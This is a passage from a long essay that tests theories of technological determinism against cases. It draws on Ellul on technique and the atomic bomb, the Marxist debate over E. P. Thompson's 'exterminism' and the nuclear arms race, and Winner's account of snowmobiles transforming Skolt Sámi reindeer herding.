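The German physicist Werner Heisenberg was a prisoner of the British when he heard about Hiroshima. In his memoirs he reconstructs the conversations that followed. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared he would harm himself. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked whether they all shared Hahn's guilt. Heisenberg thought the word did not apply, because somebody else would have discovered fission a few years later if Hahn had not. The worst of it, he said, was that "it was all so unavoidable".

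Heisenberg makes a fair point about the discovery, but he extends it to what followed. Another laboratory would very probably have found fission, whereas a bomb required a state to build factories for it. He also wrote from memory, years later, and because he had worked on uranium for the Nazi government, he had good reason to prefer a story in which nobody was responsible. The British had secretly recorded the prisoners, and the transcripts, published in 1992, give a different impression. In them, Weizsäcker suggested that the Germans had failed because the physicists did not want to succeed. Hahn did not believe him, and most historians don't either, but if Weizsäcker was right, the German bomb was avoidable.

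The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote in 1947 that it could be used for good or evil and that he could not suppress it. He thought such developments "belong to the age", and that if decent people withdrew, the work would pass to the most irresponsible engineers. Wiener gained nothing by saying this, so he is a better witness than Heisenberg. But he describes rivalry between researchers, which gives each of them a reason to continue only as long as the others do.

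J. Robert Oppenheimer's testimony is the hardest to reconcile with the view that people weigh the consequences of a technology before they build it. Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, told a security hearing in 1954 why he had opposed a hydrogen bomb in 1949 and later dropped his objections. He said the 1949 programme had made little technical sense, so people could argue that they did not want the bomb even if they could have it. The 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". He thought people had to build the bomb first and then decide what to do with it.

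This is very close to what Soustelle said, and Oppenheimer was describing his own change of mind. But he did not make the decision to go ahead. In October 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the government against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman overruled them in January 1950, about a year before anyone had a design that looked likely to work. The design's elegance, which explains why Oppenheimer stopped objecting, therefore cannot explain Truman's decision.

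Ellul gives a more ordinary reason why physicists stayed at Los Alamos: only the state could provide the equipment they needed. One said he stayed because of a special microscope that existed nowhere else. The state had power over him because it controlled that microscope, so the anecdote is better evidence of the power of the state than of the pull of efficiency.

### Who decided to build the bomb

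In October 1941 President Roosevelt agreed to a rapid investigation of whether a bomb was feasible, and at the end of 1942 he approved the money for the factories. The project cost about $2 billion. The Americans hurried mainly because they feared a German bomb, but in June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues had told Albert Speer that a bomb would take years, and Speer did not order a project on the American scale. The two governments had access to much the same science but made different decisions.

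Ellul would answer that Germany lacked the means, and it certainly had less to spare. But that answer weakens his thesis to the claim that states build what is possible when they have the resources and fear a rival, which most people would accept without Ellul's theory.

The class-power view does not explain the decision very well either. It is hard to find owners who pushed the government into the project for their own benefit. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Critics had called it a merchant of death after the First World War, and it wanted to avoid that charge again. A Marxist can reply that contractors gained valuable experience and that the government was protecting American capital as a whole. But the Soviet state built a bomb without any private owners to serve, which suggests that who owned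 industry did not matter much.

The American and Soviet governments both faced a dangerous rival. Their position resembles that of mill owners who had to buy new spinning mules or close, so the best explanation is closer to impersonal domination than to Ellul's theory, although the competitors were states and were not competing for profit. Marxists themselves disagreed about whether this kind of rivalry has anything to do with capitalism.

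The events of 1945 fit Ellul better. Germany surrendered in May, removing the original reason for the hurry, but work on the bomb continued, and in August the Americans dropped two on Japan. Officials had new reasons by then, including the hope of ending the war without an invasion. Still, nobody in power seems to have seriously considered stopping when the original reason disappeared. The weapon was nearly finished, they had to justify its enormous cost, and they still had a war to win.

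Ellul was wrong that atomic research had to pass through the bomb. Physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, more than two years before anyone exploded a bomb, and the Americans needed reactors to make plutonium for bombs. Canada and Sweden later built nuclear power stations without making a bomb, though Sweden studied making one for years before giving up the idea in the 1960s. Ellul might object that these countries benefited from what others had learned by building weapons. They did, but this objection replaces his claim about what the technique required with one about what happened to come first during a war.

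### Ellul's case against the Marxists

Ellul begins his argument against Marxism by saying that it is useless to rail against capitalism. In his view, the machine arrived in a society that was not made for it, and capitalism was only one part of the resulting disorder. To support this, he looks for harms that would continue under socialism.

Unemployment is one of Ellul's better examples. When a machine replaces workers, the capitalist tells them new jobs will appear eventually. The socialist state retrains them or sends them to another part of the country. Ellul says the first solution makes people adapt in time and the second in space, and both treat a person as a package to move about. He is right that socialism leaves a problem. But a worker with a guaranteed income and some say in where he goes is much better off than one with neither, and Ellul ignores the difference.

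Ellul explains hunger in a similar way. The Brazilian writer Josué de Castro blamed capitalism and colonialism for destroying farmland. Ellul accepts this where landowners replaced mixed farming with a single cash crop. More often, he says, people cleared new land because any expert of the time would have called it progress, and then the rivers flooded and the soil washed away. He blames this damage on ignorance and thinks a socialist government would have been just as ignorant. Ellul doesn't give figures to show that his explanation covers more cases than de Castro's.

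Ellul also tries to use a Marxist argument to support his own. Communists complained that capitalists held technique back by buying patents and leaving them unused. The American economist Thorstein Veblen had made a similar criticism, and Ellul adds that in 1933 someone bought the machines of England's largest glass factory to destroy them. He thinks such complaints show that Communists, too, judge a society by how freely it lets technique develop. He concludes that capitalism will perish because it can't keep up with technique.

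The first conclusion is shrewd, but the facts count against the second. If owners can buy an efficient machine and break it up, they can do what automatism is supposed to prevent. Technical progress also hasn't brought down capitalism in the seventy years since Ellul wrote. Firms have found ways to make money from new machines, and to delay those machines when delay suits the firm.

In one passage, Ellul comes close to conceding the argument to the Marxists. He says technique has to yield money under capitalism, prestige under Communism and force under Fascism, and that without such motives nobody would fund research and there would be no technique. But his point is that rulers with very different motives all end up funding the same thing, which is roughly what happened with the bomb.

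### From technique to a system

In *The Technological System* (1980), first published in French in 1977, Ellul says that technology is no longer just the main influence on society but has become a system. He borrows a comparison of old and new factories. In the old factory, separate workshops kept stocks of parts, so a mistake in one did not stop the others. In the new one, material flows through a single line of large machines, and a control room relies on computers to track it. Ellul thinks society has come to resemble the new factory.

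Ellul draws on the Czech philosopher Radovan Richta, who argued in the 1960s that industrial society was giving way to a different kind and that scientific invention had replaced human labour as the source of value. Ellul concludes that Marx's analysis, in which profit comes from the unpaid part of the worker's day, no longer applies. This doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, because a firm may earn more from a patent than from its factory and still depend on wage workers, including those who worked on the patent. Marx had expected science to do more of the work, and he thought this would cause problems for capital, not make it unimportant.

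Ellul also criticises Richta for being too hopeful. Richta believed that technology, left to itself, would dissolve hierarchies and free people to develop their abilities. Ellul replies that technology consists of instruments of power and therefore produces domination. The same reply would apply to Marxists who think it is enough to change who owns the machines.

Ellul answers people who say that capital or the state is really in charge by arguing that both have to act through technical means and accept what those means require. A minister who funds a reactor, for example, must also find engineers, guards and somewhere to put the waste. Ellul is right about this, but these requirements only limit the state's freedom, because the minister could have refused to fund the reactor.

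In *The Technological System*, Ellul argues that the system lacks feedback. A thermostat corrects the cause of a problem by turning off the heating when the room gets too warm. Societies tend to leave the cause alone and add something else to treat its effects. The earlier book gives the example of disposal units in kitchen sinks. The waste from them polluted the rivers, and engineers then had to find ways of putting oxygen back into the water. Nobody suggested removing the disposal units. Ellul describes a common habit well, but people do sometimes remove the cause. Many governments banned the insecticide DDT, which Ellul had warned about, once they understood the harm it did.

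### Are technicians a new ruling class?

In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul describes technicians as a new ruling class, which sounds like a Marxist theory with different rulers. If engineers, planners and administrators hold power because they alone understand the system, then someone is in control after all. His account of the Aquitaine campaign has the same difficulty. He objects both to certain people, the "technicists" who seek authoritarian power, and to a process, technique, which determines people's lives without their being able to intervene.

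Ellul could reconcile the two claims by saying that technicians rule over other people but do not decide where technique is going. Several of his other remarks fit this reading. In the earlier book, he says that no single technician commands the whole any longer. In the later one, he discusses the sociologist Alain Touraine, who had also seen new classes of technicians and bureaucrats, and says that these classes can be reduced to the necessities of the technological system.

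This is consistent, but it leaves Ellul with a weak idea of a ruling class. Marx's capitalists also work under pressures they did not create, yet they own something they can sell, hand down to their children and defend in court. Technicians as such own nothing of the kind, and an employer can dismiss them. Oppenheimer was as eminent a technician as anyone in America, yet the government revoked his security clearance after a hearing in 1954. Officials who knew little physics had more power over him than he had over them. Experts often get their way, but usually because a minister, a general or an owner finds their advice useful.

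### Does Ellul treat an abstraction as an agent?

Ellul writes that technique refuses moral judgments, demands immediate application and sets its own limits. Critics have called this reification, or treating an abstraction as a thing that acts. The criticism is fair as a point about his wording, because "technique" is a name for methods, and methods can't refuse or demand anything.

In the foreword to the American edition, Ellul says he is describing large groups and general trends and does not deny individual freedom. Winner traces this approach to the French sociologist Émile Durkheim. People kill themselves for private reasons, but Durkheim thought a country's suicide rate was a fact about the society, and he looked for its causes in other social facts. Ellul treats technical progress the same way. A laboratory may close or an invention may fail, but he thinks technique as a whole keeps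 growing.

Winner partly objects to this because Ellul leaves individual decisions out of his account from the start, then concludes that they don't matter. But he also thinks critics often quibble over Ellul's methods to avoid facing his conclusions. He describes self-augmentation as the work of thousands of people in science and engineering, supported by beliefs that most of society shares. Near the end of *Autonomous Technology*, he also explains Ellul's talk of a "soul" in technique in human terms. People depend on systems they don't understand, and this makes the systems seem alive to them.

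Both of Winner's readings make Ellul's claim defensible by putting people back into it. Ellul says, for example, that police techniques have as their necessary end the supervision of everybody, and he cites the files that the Paris police were keeping in 1951 on anyone they had ever suspected. If we describe the people involved instead of the abstraction, detectives ask for more files because they want to catch more criminals, the prefect agrees because he wants results, and the public does not object because it wants to feel safe. This removes the mystery, but each of those people could have acted differently, so Ellul's claim that the outcome is necessary now needs an argument, which the abstraction had made easy to skip.

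### Efficient for what?

A method can be efficient only for a purpose. The army wanted bombs, so the reactors at Hanford produced plutonium and released their heat into the Columbia River. They were very good at producing plutonium, though useless as power stations. No calculation could have shown that they were the one best kind of reactor until somebody had said what they were for.

Ellul says that technique pursues no end, but he sometimes relies on people's purposes without noticing. He says that driving into one's neighbours is a crime and not a use of the car, because nobody created cars to kill people. By the same reasoning, dropping an atomic bomb on a city is a proper use of the bomb, but only because its makers intended it for that. He also mentions industries that gave up very high output for steadier output, and explains that the old method was less efficient "from another point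 of view". If efficiency can be judged from several points of view, somebody has to choose between them, and a Marxist will ask who makes that choice.

Ellul's best reply is that people often stop discussing the purpose once a good method is available. Oppenheimer's remark about the hydrogen bomb is an example. But this reply describes how people behave, and it may be truer of physicists with a beautiful design than of treasury officials who have to find the money.

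### What would prove him wrong

In the same foreword, Ellul names three events that could prove his forecast false: a general war could destroy technological society, God could intervene, or enough people could become aware of the threat and decide to assert their freedom. People could bring about only the third by political means, and Ellul says sociology cannot take it into account. He insists that he is describing what is probable and is not a fatalist.

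Ellul's treatment of exceptions makes his theory harder to test. He says that people abandon a harmful technique only because of some new technical advance, and when a particular line of development stops, he says that his law applies to techniques as a whole. Winner reports that an international group of molecular biologists halted some of their own research on DNA in 1974 and 1975. It was the first such moratorium in memory. An admirer of Ellul can point out how soon the biologists resumed, but if they had never resumed, he could still have said that biology as a whole continued to grow.

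Some of Ellul's claims are definite enough to check, however. He writes that people necessarily use every technique as soon as it is available, whether it is good or evil, and he calls this the principal law of the age. No state has dropped an atomic bomb on an enemy since August 1945, although the United States and the Soviet Union each built many thousands. Ellul could reply that threatening people with a bomb is a way of using it, but he could not say that about South Africa, which built six and dismantled them around 1990. Its government no longer faced the same enemies and was preparing to give up white minority rule, so it had political reasons to get rid of the bombs and not leave them to its successors.

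## The nuclear arms race: a dispute among Marxists

By 1980 the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other many times over, but both were still building new missiles. Ellul could explain this, since he thought the bomb was a stage technique had to go through. Marxists found the build-up harder to explain, because no ruling class could hope to profit from a war that would kill it along with everyone else.

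The English Marxist historian E. P. Thompson thought the left was looking for a purpose behind the arms race that no longer existed. He was campaigning against NATO's December 1979 decision to station American cruise and Pershing II missiles in western Europe. In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization* (1980), he suggested that the danger of war might be simply "the product of a messy inertia".

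### Thompson's argument

Thompson was struck by how little the growth of the arsenals depended on relations between the two governments. By his figures, they had 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979. He expected some 24,000 by 1985, even if both sides kept to SALT II, the arms treaty they had signed in 1979. The usual explanation for the build-up was that each side's leaders were reacting to the other. Thompson accepted that crises accelerated it, but it had also accelerated in the mid-1970s, when the superpowers were on better terms. American spending on defence procurement rose from $45.8 billion in 1976 to $69 billion in 1979, though inflation accounts for part of the rise.

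His British example is more persuasive. In 1973 a Conservative government authorised Chevaline, a project to modernise the warheads on Britain's Polaris missiles. Two Labour prime ministers kept it going, and in January 1980 a Conservative minister announced the £1,000 million project to a startled Parliament. According to Thompson, one motive was to give the scientists at the Aldermaston weapons laboratory something to do.

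Thompson argued that any weapon in development gathers supporters. Scientists want to show what their work can do, managers want to test improvements, and rival armed services each want the newest equipment. American companies also wanted contracts, but the state was their only customer and guaranteed their profits. He thought the profit motive helped drive the arms race, but that ideology and bureaucratic habit contributed more. Nobody made a profit from Soviet missiles, yet the Soviet arsenal had grown steadily since the mid-1960s. He compared the Soviet state to a badly run university with an engineering department so powerful that it picks the vice-chancellor, takes most of the research money and packs every committee.

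Politicians became involved late in this process. NATO presented its new missiles as a response to the SS-20, a Soviet missile that threatened western Europe. Thompson replied that NATO had endorsed the strategy behind the new missiles in 1967, and that American engineers had begun developing them before anyone in the West had heard of the SS-20. He also feared that politicians would have no time to decide anything in a crisis. He thought a missile would take about ten minutes to fly between the hemispheres. Missiles fired from land took nearer thirty, although a submarine close to the coast could strike in about ten.

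Thompson thought American arms makers were more inventive and Soviet ones more inclined to copy. But he also thought the long confrontation had made the two societies more alike, because each new weapon on one side gave the other side's armourers a reason to ask for more. Rulers in both countries also came to need the threat of war to justify their privileges and silence their critics. So he thought it was too mild to say that each country had a military-industrial complex, when each had become one.

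This led him to adapt Marx's sentence that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Thompson asked what we get from mills that grind out "the means of human extermination". He answered "exterminism", meaning the characteristics of a society that push it towards exterminating multitudes. Its base was the weapons system and everyone who designed, made, guarded and justified the weapons. Like militarism, it could take hold under capitalism or Soviet rule. Thompson did not claim that anyone intended it, or that it was a new economic system.

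He concluded that exterminism was a human issue, not a "class issue". He wanted churches, trade unions, ecologists and east European dissidents to campaign together in both blocs, and he was impatient with socialists who thought such allies would contaminate the class struggle.

### The replies

In 1982 Verso published *Exterminism and Cold War*, a collection of essays on the subject by Thompson and more than a dozen others, many of whom disagreed with him. One contributor, the Welsh critic Raymond Williams, had long argued against technological determinism. In *The Politics of Nuclear Disarmament*, he asked who "gave us" the hand-mill, the steam-mill and the missile factories. He granted that people who did not foresee a weapon had done much of the basic research behind the bomb. But turning that knowledge into an invention, and the invention into a weapons system, took deliberate choices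 and a great deal of public money. The states that built the bomb were already burning cities from the air and wanted to destroy them more thoroughly.

Williams is right about how the bomb began. He also says that governments went on seeking nuclear weapons just as consciously afterwards. His disagreement with Thompson on this point is smaller than it seems, because Thompson agreed that every addition to the arsenals resulted from somebody's choice, and asked where such choices came from. The Labour ministers who inherited Chevaline could have cancelled it. But cancelling a half-finished project means having to explain the wasted money, which a minister can leave to his successor by letting the project continue.

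The American Marxist Mike Davis made a larger objection in *Nuclear Imperialism and Extended Deterrence* (1982). He conceded that Marxists had produced no original analysis of the arms race, that the arms lobby in Washington mattered, and that a nuclear war could start by accident. But he thought Thompson had mistaken a purposeful policy for a mindless process. Thompson claimed that the combined effect of small, scattered causes, such as ambitious scientists and rival armed services, had taken over whole societies, but Davis found those causes too weak to produce such an effect.

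Davis argued that the United States relied on nuclear weapons to protect its freedom to intervene in the Third World. If American troops were fighting a revolutionary government and the United States could threaten to win at every stage of a wider war, Soviet leaders might decide not to help that government. Weapons that seemed redundant for preventing an attack on the United States could therefore still be useful for what Davis called extended deterrence. Using a list compiled by Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, he pointed out that the United States had come close to using the bomb over Korea, Indochina, Taiwan, Cuba and the Middle East, but hardly ever over Europe.

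Davis's best evidence comes from Eugene Rostow, whom Reagan had chosen to run the American arms control agency. Rostow told the Senate in 1981 that nuclear superiority should let the country use military force "with comparative freedom". So someone in power did have a purpose for the extra weapons, much the one a Marxist would expect. But Davis also says that the policy had failed for most of forty years. It had not saved the American side in Vietnam or prevented a revolution in Cuba. A government that keeps buying weapons that rarely serve their purpose may be stubborn or mistaken, as Davis thought, but such buying is also what Thompson meant by inertia.

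Davis has less to say about why the Soviet Union tried to match the American arsenal. He points out that hostile bases surrounded it and that it had suffered far more from invasion than the United States. This explains why it wanted a deterrent, but not why it kept copying one American weapon after another once its first long-range missiles were in place.

Chris Harman, a member of Britain's Socialist Workers Party who did not contribute to the collection, responded to that argument in *Marxism and the Missiles* (1980). He accepted Thompson's picture of two elites trapped by their rivalry, but denied that it was new. Marx had already described capitalists who must accumulate or go out of business. During the First World War, the Bolshevik Nikolai Bukharin extended the argument to states, which he thought had become so closely tied to their big firms that war was another way of competing.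 Harman treated the Soviet Union as one more competitor and called it "USSR Ltd". In his account, it exploited its workers to build heavy industry, used that industry to make weapons, and then sought more resources abroad.

This is impersonal domination among states, and it explains the Soviet build-up better than Davis does. But it also uses the word "capitalism" very broadly. It counts a country without private owners, where firms did not compete for customers, as capitalist largely because the country had to keep up with its enemies, which kings also had to do. Harman can point out that Soviet planners held down living standards in order to invest, but almost any government might do the same if it feared invasion.

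### What Thompson took back

The argument resumed in 1990, after the communist governments of eastern Europe had fallen. Fred Halliday, whose chapter *The sources of the new cold war* had appeared in the 1982 collection, claimed that events had confirmed his long-held view of the Cold War as a contest between two different social systems, one of which had now won.

In *The Ends of Cold War*, Thompson conceded that some of the criticism was just, insofar as he had presented exterminism as a determined process. He explained that he had written the essay early in 1980, before there was a mass peace movement, to shake Marxists out of inaction. He still held that the two sides had shaped and provoked each other, which he called reciprocity. He also complained that critics had ignored his 1981 lecture *Beyond the Cold War*, in which he had imagined people in both halves of Europe ending the division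 themselves. He thought the lecture read quite well after the autumn of 1989.

Halliday, in *A Reply to Edward Thompson*, granted that forces inside each bloc had helped keep the conflict going. But he did not accept that the two sides had grown alike, and he thought they had been fighting about the difference between their systems. He also said the peace movement had played no major part in ending the Cold War. No NATO country had elected a government opposed to the new missiles, and the missiles had been deployed.

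### The missiles that governments scrapped

In 1980 Thompson had warned that the arrival of cruise missiles in 1983 might mark a point of no return. The missiles arrived that year, but in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty banning all of both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the middle of 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, including the cruise missiles, the Pershings and the SS-20s, and each had sent inspectors to check on the other.

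These were modern weapons in working order, and the people who made them for a living still had their jobs. Neither country had changed its owners by 1987. The treaty therefore counts against the idea that the arms race had passed out of political control, including Thompson's own fear that it was becoming irreversible. It also fits poorly with Harman's claims that a government which slowed down risked humiliation and that economic trouble made both sides arm faster. The Soviet economy was in serious trouble, and Gorbachev responded by seeking arms cuts.

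The peace movement's share of the credit is harder to judge. The treaty broadly followed an offer Reagan made in 1981 to cancel the new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Protests in Europe gave him a reason to make the offer, but many people at the time thought he made it because he expected Moscow to refuse.

The history of the MX, a long-range American missile, supports both sides of the argument. Under the plan Thompson described, the air force would move the missiles among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah so that Soviet planners could not tell where to aim. He said the system would undoubtedly be the greatest single artefact of any civilisation. Ranchers and the Mormon church objected, and Reagan, who favoured new weapons, dropped the shelters in 1981. The air force still got 50 of the missiles and put them in old silos, where they were as easy to hit as the ones they replaced.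 Political opposition had stopped the shelters, but the missile was still deployed after the main argument for building it in that form no longer applied.

The reductions went much further after the Soviet Union broke up. By the usual estimates, the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and a little over 12,000 by 2025. These totals include short-range weapons, reserves and retired warheads not yet dismantled, so they are not comparable with Thompson's figures. Some of the cuts did not need a treaty. In the autumn of 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied within days with similar measures. As Thompson said, each side could provoke the other into arming, but one side's cuts could also lead the other to make cuts.

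Halliday can fairly claim that the deepest cuts came once one system had prevailed. His theory explains later events less well, because he had expected the rivalry to end when the difference between the systems disappeared. Russia has had a capitalist economy since the 1990s, yet the rivalry came back. The United States left the 1987 treaty in August 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile and complaining that the treaty did not bind China. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. That treaty expired in February 2026 because its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600 by 2024, according to the Pentagon.

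Harman's account of rival states explains this period better than it explains 1987. China was outside the treaties, so as its arsenal grew, each limit that Washington and Moscow accepted seemed a greater disadvantage. But China's growing arsenal did not force anyone to let inspections lapse, and governments had negotiated with worse enemies before.

Inertia explains how quickly the two countries could build again better than it explains why the agreements failed. Neither had given up its weapons laboratories or its ability to destroy the other. The Russian state kept control of most of its missile builders when it privatised much of the economy, so their history is an imperfect test of what new owners would do. Some Soviet design bureaus survived the collapse of the Soviet Union and developed new missiles for Russia.

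## Snowmobiles in Lapland: Winner on changes nobody chose

In the 1960s, the reindeer herders of northern Finland began buying snowmobiles because they wanted to work faster. No government ordered them to, and no enemy threatened them if they didn't. Within about ten years, most families in the village of Sevettijärvi had stopped herding. Winner retells their story in *Autonomous Technology* to show that people can freely choose a machine without choosing its consequences.

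The villagers were Skolt Sámi, a small branch of the people whom outsiders then called Lapps. Most had moved to Sevettijärvi after the Second World War, when Finland lost their old home to the Soviet Union. The anthropologist Pertti Pelto lived among them in 1958–59, before anyone there had a snowmobile, and returned in 1967. For his book *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973), he compared who owned reindeer in 1958 and in 1971. Few studies of a new machine have such good evidence from before it arrived. But Pelto had no similar village without snowmobiles to compare with Sevettijärvi, so he could not easily separate the effects of snowmobiles from those of other changes in those years.

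### How the reindeer became wild

Before the snowmobile, herders travelled on skis and in sleds pulled by reindeer, though Winner says dogs pulled the sleds. In winter they spent weeks at a time with their animals, which kept the reindeer used to people. The first snowmobiles reached northern Finland from Canada at the end of 1961, and a schoolteacher brought one to the Sevettijärvi area for fishing trips.

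Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971), in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions*, describe how snowmobiles spread in neighbouring Utsjoki, where herders were the first in Finland to use them for work. Four herders bought snowmobiles in late 1962. They were young, wealthy and influential in the local herding association, and they persuaded others to follow. Within four years everyone in Utsjoki had given up the reindeer sled. The last to do so was a 70-year-old man, who also bought a snowmobile.

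The herders had to work out for themselves how to use the snowmobile. Eight to ten drivers searched an area of about 2,000 square kilometres for small groups of reindeer, pushed them together on a ridge and went home for the night. They repeated this until they had 1,000 or more animals, then drove the whole herd to a corral. They held six main roundups in the 1968–69 season, whereas before they could manage only one or two.

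Because of the same methods, herders at Sevettijärvi hardly saw their reindeer between roundups, and the animals became wild. The herds also produced fewer calves, possibly because the chases exhausted pregnant females. According to Everett Rogers, who summarised Pelto's findings in later editions of *Diffusion of Innovations*, the average household had 52 reindeer before the snowmobile and 12 in 1971, and about two-thirds of households had left herding. The British anthropologist Tim Ingold recalls in the prologue to *Hunters, Pastoralists and Ranchers* (1980) that he could see no herds when he arrived among the Skolts. When he asked whether he should buy a few reindeer, people told him certainly not, because he would probably never get hold of them again.

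Winner says that from one point of view the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing, and that from another they "never knew what hit them". He adds that an egalitarian society became hierarchical "almost overnight". Müller-Wille and Pelto write more cautiously of an "apparent increase" in social stratification, and their account of Utsjoki shows that some herders were already much richer than others. Besides the harm from snowmobiles, the herds suffered from pastures damaged by overgrazing, and in the spring of 1968 several hundred reindeer starved in one Utsjoki district after an extreme winter.

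### What a determinist would have to show

Winner splits the strongest form of technological determinism into the claims that technology determines a society's other arrangements and that it is the main source of social change. Few thinkers have accepted both, but the anthropologist Leslie White did. He pictured every culture as three layers, with technology at the bottom, social systems in the middle and philosophy on top, and he thought technology determined the form of the other two.

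Winner rejects this because nobody could prove it. Climate, religion, markets and population also change societies, and we can't separate their effects well enough to rank them. Societies shape their technology too, so Japanese and Italian engineers may build different machines for the same job. A more common objection is that people remain free to turn a new device down. Winner agrees, but thinks people often use this as an excuse to stop thinking about the subject.

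The herders' experience partly supports him on both points. Those in Utsjoki stopped using dogs to move reindeer into the corral, then changed their minds and brought them back. Skolts who worked in forests, where a snowmobile is harder to drive, kept using both dogs and men on skis. Nakada (2021) surveyed four groups of forest herders in Sakha, in eastern Siberia, and found that they had kept using sleds alongside snowmobiles, so the sled did not disappear everywhere. The snowmobile may not even have been the biggest cause of change in the Skolts' lives, since they had recently lost their homeland.

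Winner still thinks determinists have noticed something real, which he explains with Marx's point that every generation inherits its forces of production. Marx wrote in 1846 that people are not free to choose these forces, because earlier generations produced them. The reindeer were already wild when Skolts born in 1965 were growing up, so that generation had no say in the change.

Marx also thought that people's needs grow with their means of production. Winner's example is soap, which people came to see as a necessity only after factories made it cheaply. In Sevettijärvi, families began to want washing machines, telephones and chain saws, and whether they could afford them depended largely on how well they had adapted to the snowmobile.

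Third, Winner borrows a phrase from *Capital*. Marx says that early workshops found by experience the best way to divide up their work, "as it were behind the backs of actors". Winner applies this to technical change in general. People make one small adjustment after another, and although each may be sensible, nobody ever chooses the combined result.

### Did Marx think the mill made the lord?

Winner says Marx treated the forces of production as the main cause of change in all of history. The most famous evidence is the sentence about the hand-mill and the steam-mill in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx's attack on Proudhon. Thompson later adapted that sentence for the arms race.

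The claim that the hand-mill gave people the feudal lord is poor history, because people ground grain by hand long before there were feudal lords. The French historian Marc Bloch showed in a 1935 essay on the watermill that many lords tried to get rid of hand-mills. They owned the watermills and charged peasants to use them, so they lost money when a family ground its own flour. At St Albans in England, the abbot was the lord and decided which mill people could have. He confiscated the townspeople's millstones and paved a floor with them.

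The philosopher G. A. Cohen nevertheless defended a version of the theory in *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978). He argued that the forces of production tend to grow because people face scarcity and are clever enough to find better methods and rational enough to keep them. Relations of production last while they help this growth and give way when they hold it back. Cohen compared this to saying that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. He could therefore accept that capitalists did a great deal to develop machinery and still say that capitalism arose because it suited the forces of production at that stage.

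Biologists can explain the bones by natural selection. Critics such as Jon Elster, who also worked on Marx, asked Cohen for a similar mechanism in history. The class that benefits from relations that hold back production will want to keep them, so it is not obvious what would remove them. Sevettijärvi is also an awkward case for Cohen, because its people adopted a more powerful machine and ended up with far fewer reindeer. But one village can't refute his claim, which describes a tendency over centuries.

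The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg thought that the determinist reading of Marx gets his order of events wrong. In *Marx as a Student of Technology* (1976), he pointed out that the *Communist Manifesto* starts with new overseas markets. Workshops grow to supply them, and steam power comes only when the workshops can't keep up. In *Capital*, employers hire wage workers for some two centuries while production still relies on craftsmen's hand tools, so by Marx's account there were capitalists well before there was a steam-mill.

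In *Marx and the Machine* (1984), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie further objected that Marx counted labour power among the forces of production, so a theory that puts those forces first does not necessarily put technology first. Winner does include labour in his definition, but he lists human power with steam, water and coal, as if workers contributed only physical strength. MacKenzie also argued that *Capital* describes social relations shaping machines. In its account, employers gathered workers under their command, found that skilled workers could still resist, and used machinery to overcome that resistance.

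Rosenberg and MacKenzie are more convincing about *Capital*, but Cohen can cite the 1859 preface, where Marx says that relations of production correspond to a given stage in the development of the productive forces. Marx seems to have been more of a determinist when he summed up history in a page than when he wrote about it at length. Winner's own theory does not depend on who is right, because it assumes only inherited tools, changing needs and many small adjustments, not that technology is the main cause of anything.

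### Drift

Winner suggests calling this kind of change "technological drift" rather than determinism, because innovators cannot foresee how their separate inventions will affect one another. He builds on the economist Robert Heilbroner, who argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technological determinism is a problem specific to a period when people have set technical change loose but have only rudimentary means of guiding it.

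Heilbroner specified that he meant the epoch of "high capitalism and low socialism", but Winner's quotation omits those words, so the passage reads as if the pace of invention alone were the problem. Heilbroner thought that technical change seems automatic in a market economy because firms have to respond to prices and competitors, and that a society with stronger public control might direct it. His view is closer to the idea of impersonal domination than to Ellul's.

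Winner's example of drift is the supertanker. The shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis decides to build a fleet, and his designers decide the ships' size and how the crews will work. Then a badly built tanker breaks up on the rocks and covers the beaches in oil. Winner writes that "we do not remember having been consulted," and asks whether it makes sense to say that "we" chose the design, the company, the laws of the sea and the wreck.

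The example supports drift less than Winner thinks, because most people having no say does not mean that nobody had one. When the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, it was flying the flag of Liberia, which let American shipowners avoid higher taxes and wages. Nobody wanted the wreck, but identifiable people had decided how much risk to run and who would bear it. Winner partly admits this when he says that a few people make choices that bind the many.

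Winner is more persuasive when he says that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that people seldom try to prevent them. City officials, for example, could easily have foreseen that traffic would make the streets noisier, and could have limited the noise before it harmed anyone's health. Winner thinks people seldom try because everyone expects a new technology to do more than its makers planned, and hopes the surprises will be good.

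Jouni Kitti, in *Reindeer herding of the Finnish Sámi*, credits the snowmobile with a benefit nobody bought it for. He says it rid the region of hydatid disease, which people caught from dogs that had picked up the parasite from reindeer. The herding dogs virtually disappeared, he says, which broke the cycle of infection. This can't be the whole explanation, since some herders kept their dogs.

Drift also makes it hard for people to defend themselves politically. Winner argues that they often learn what they have lost only when it is too late to do more than ask for compensation. He is replying to the many American political scientists who assumed that citizens who are about to be harmed will form a group and bargain. His account fits the Skolts well, since a family's tame reindeer had gone by the time the family knew it was among the losers.

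### The technological imperative

Drift concerns results that people did not plan, while Winner's "technological imperative" is what they have to provide before a machine will work at all. He defines technologies as "structures whose conditions of operation demand the restructuring of their environments". Cars are useless without roads, fuel and mechanics, and heart transplants created a shortage of donor hearts. People who choose a technology usually don't know in advance how many such requirements they will have to meet.

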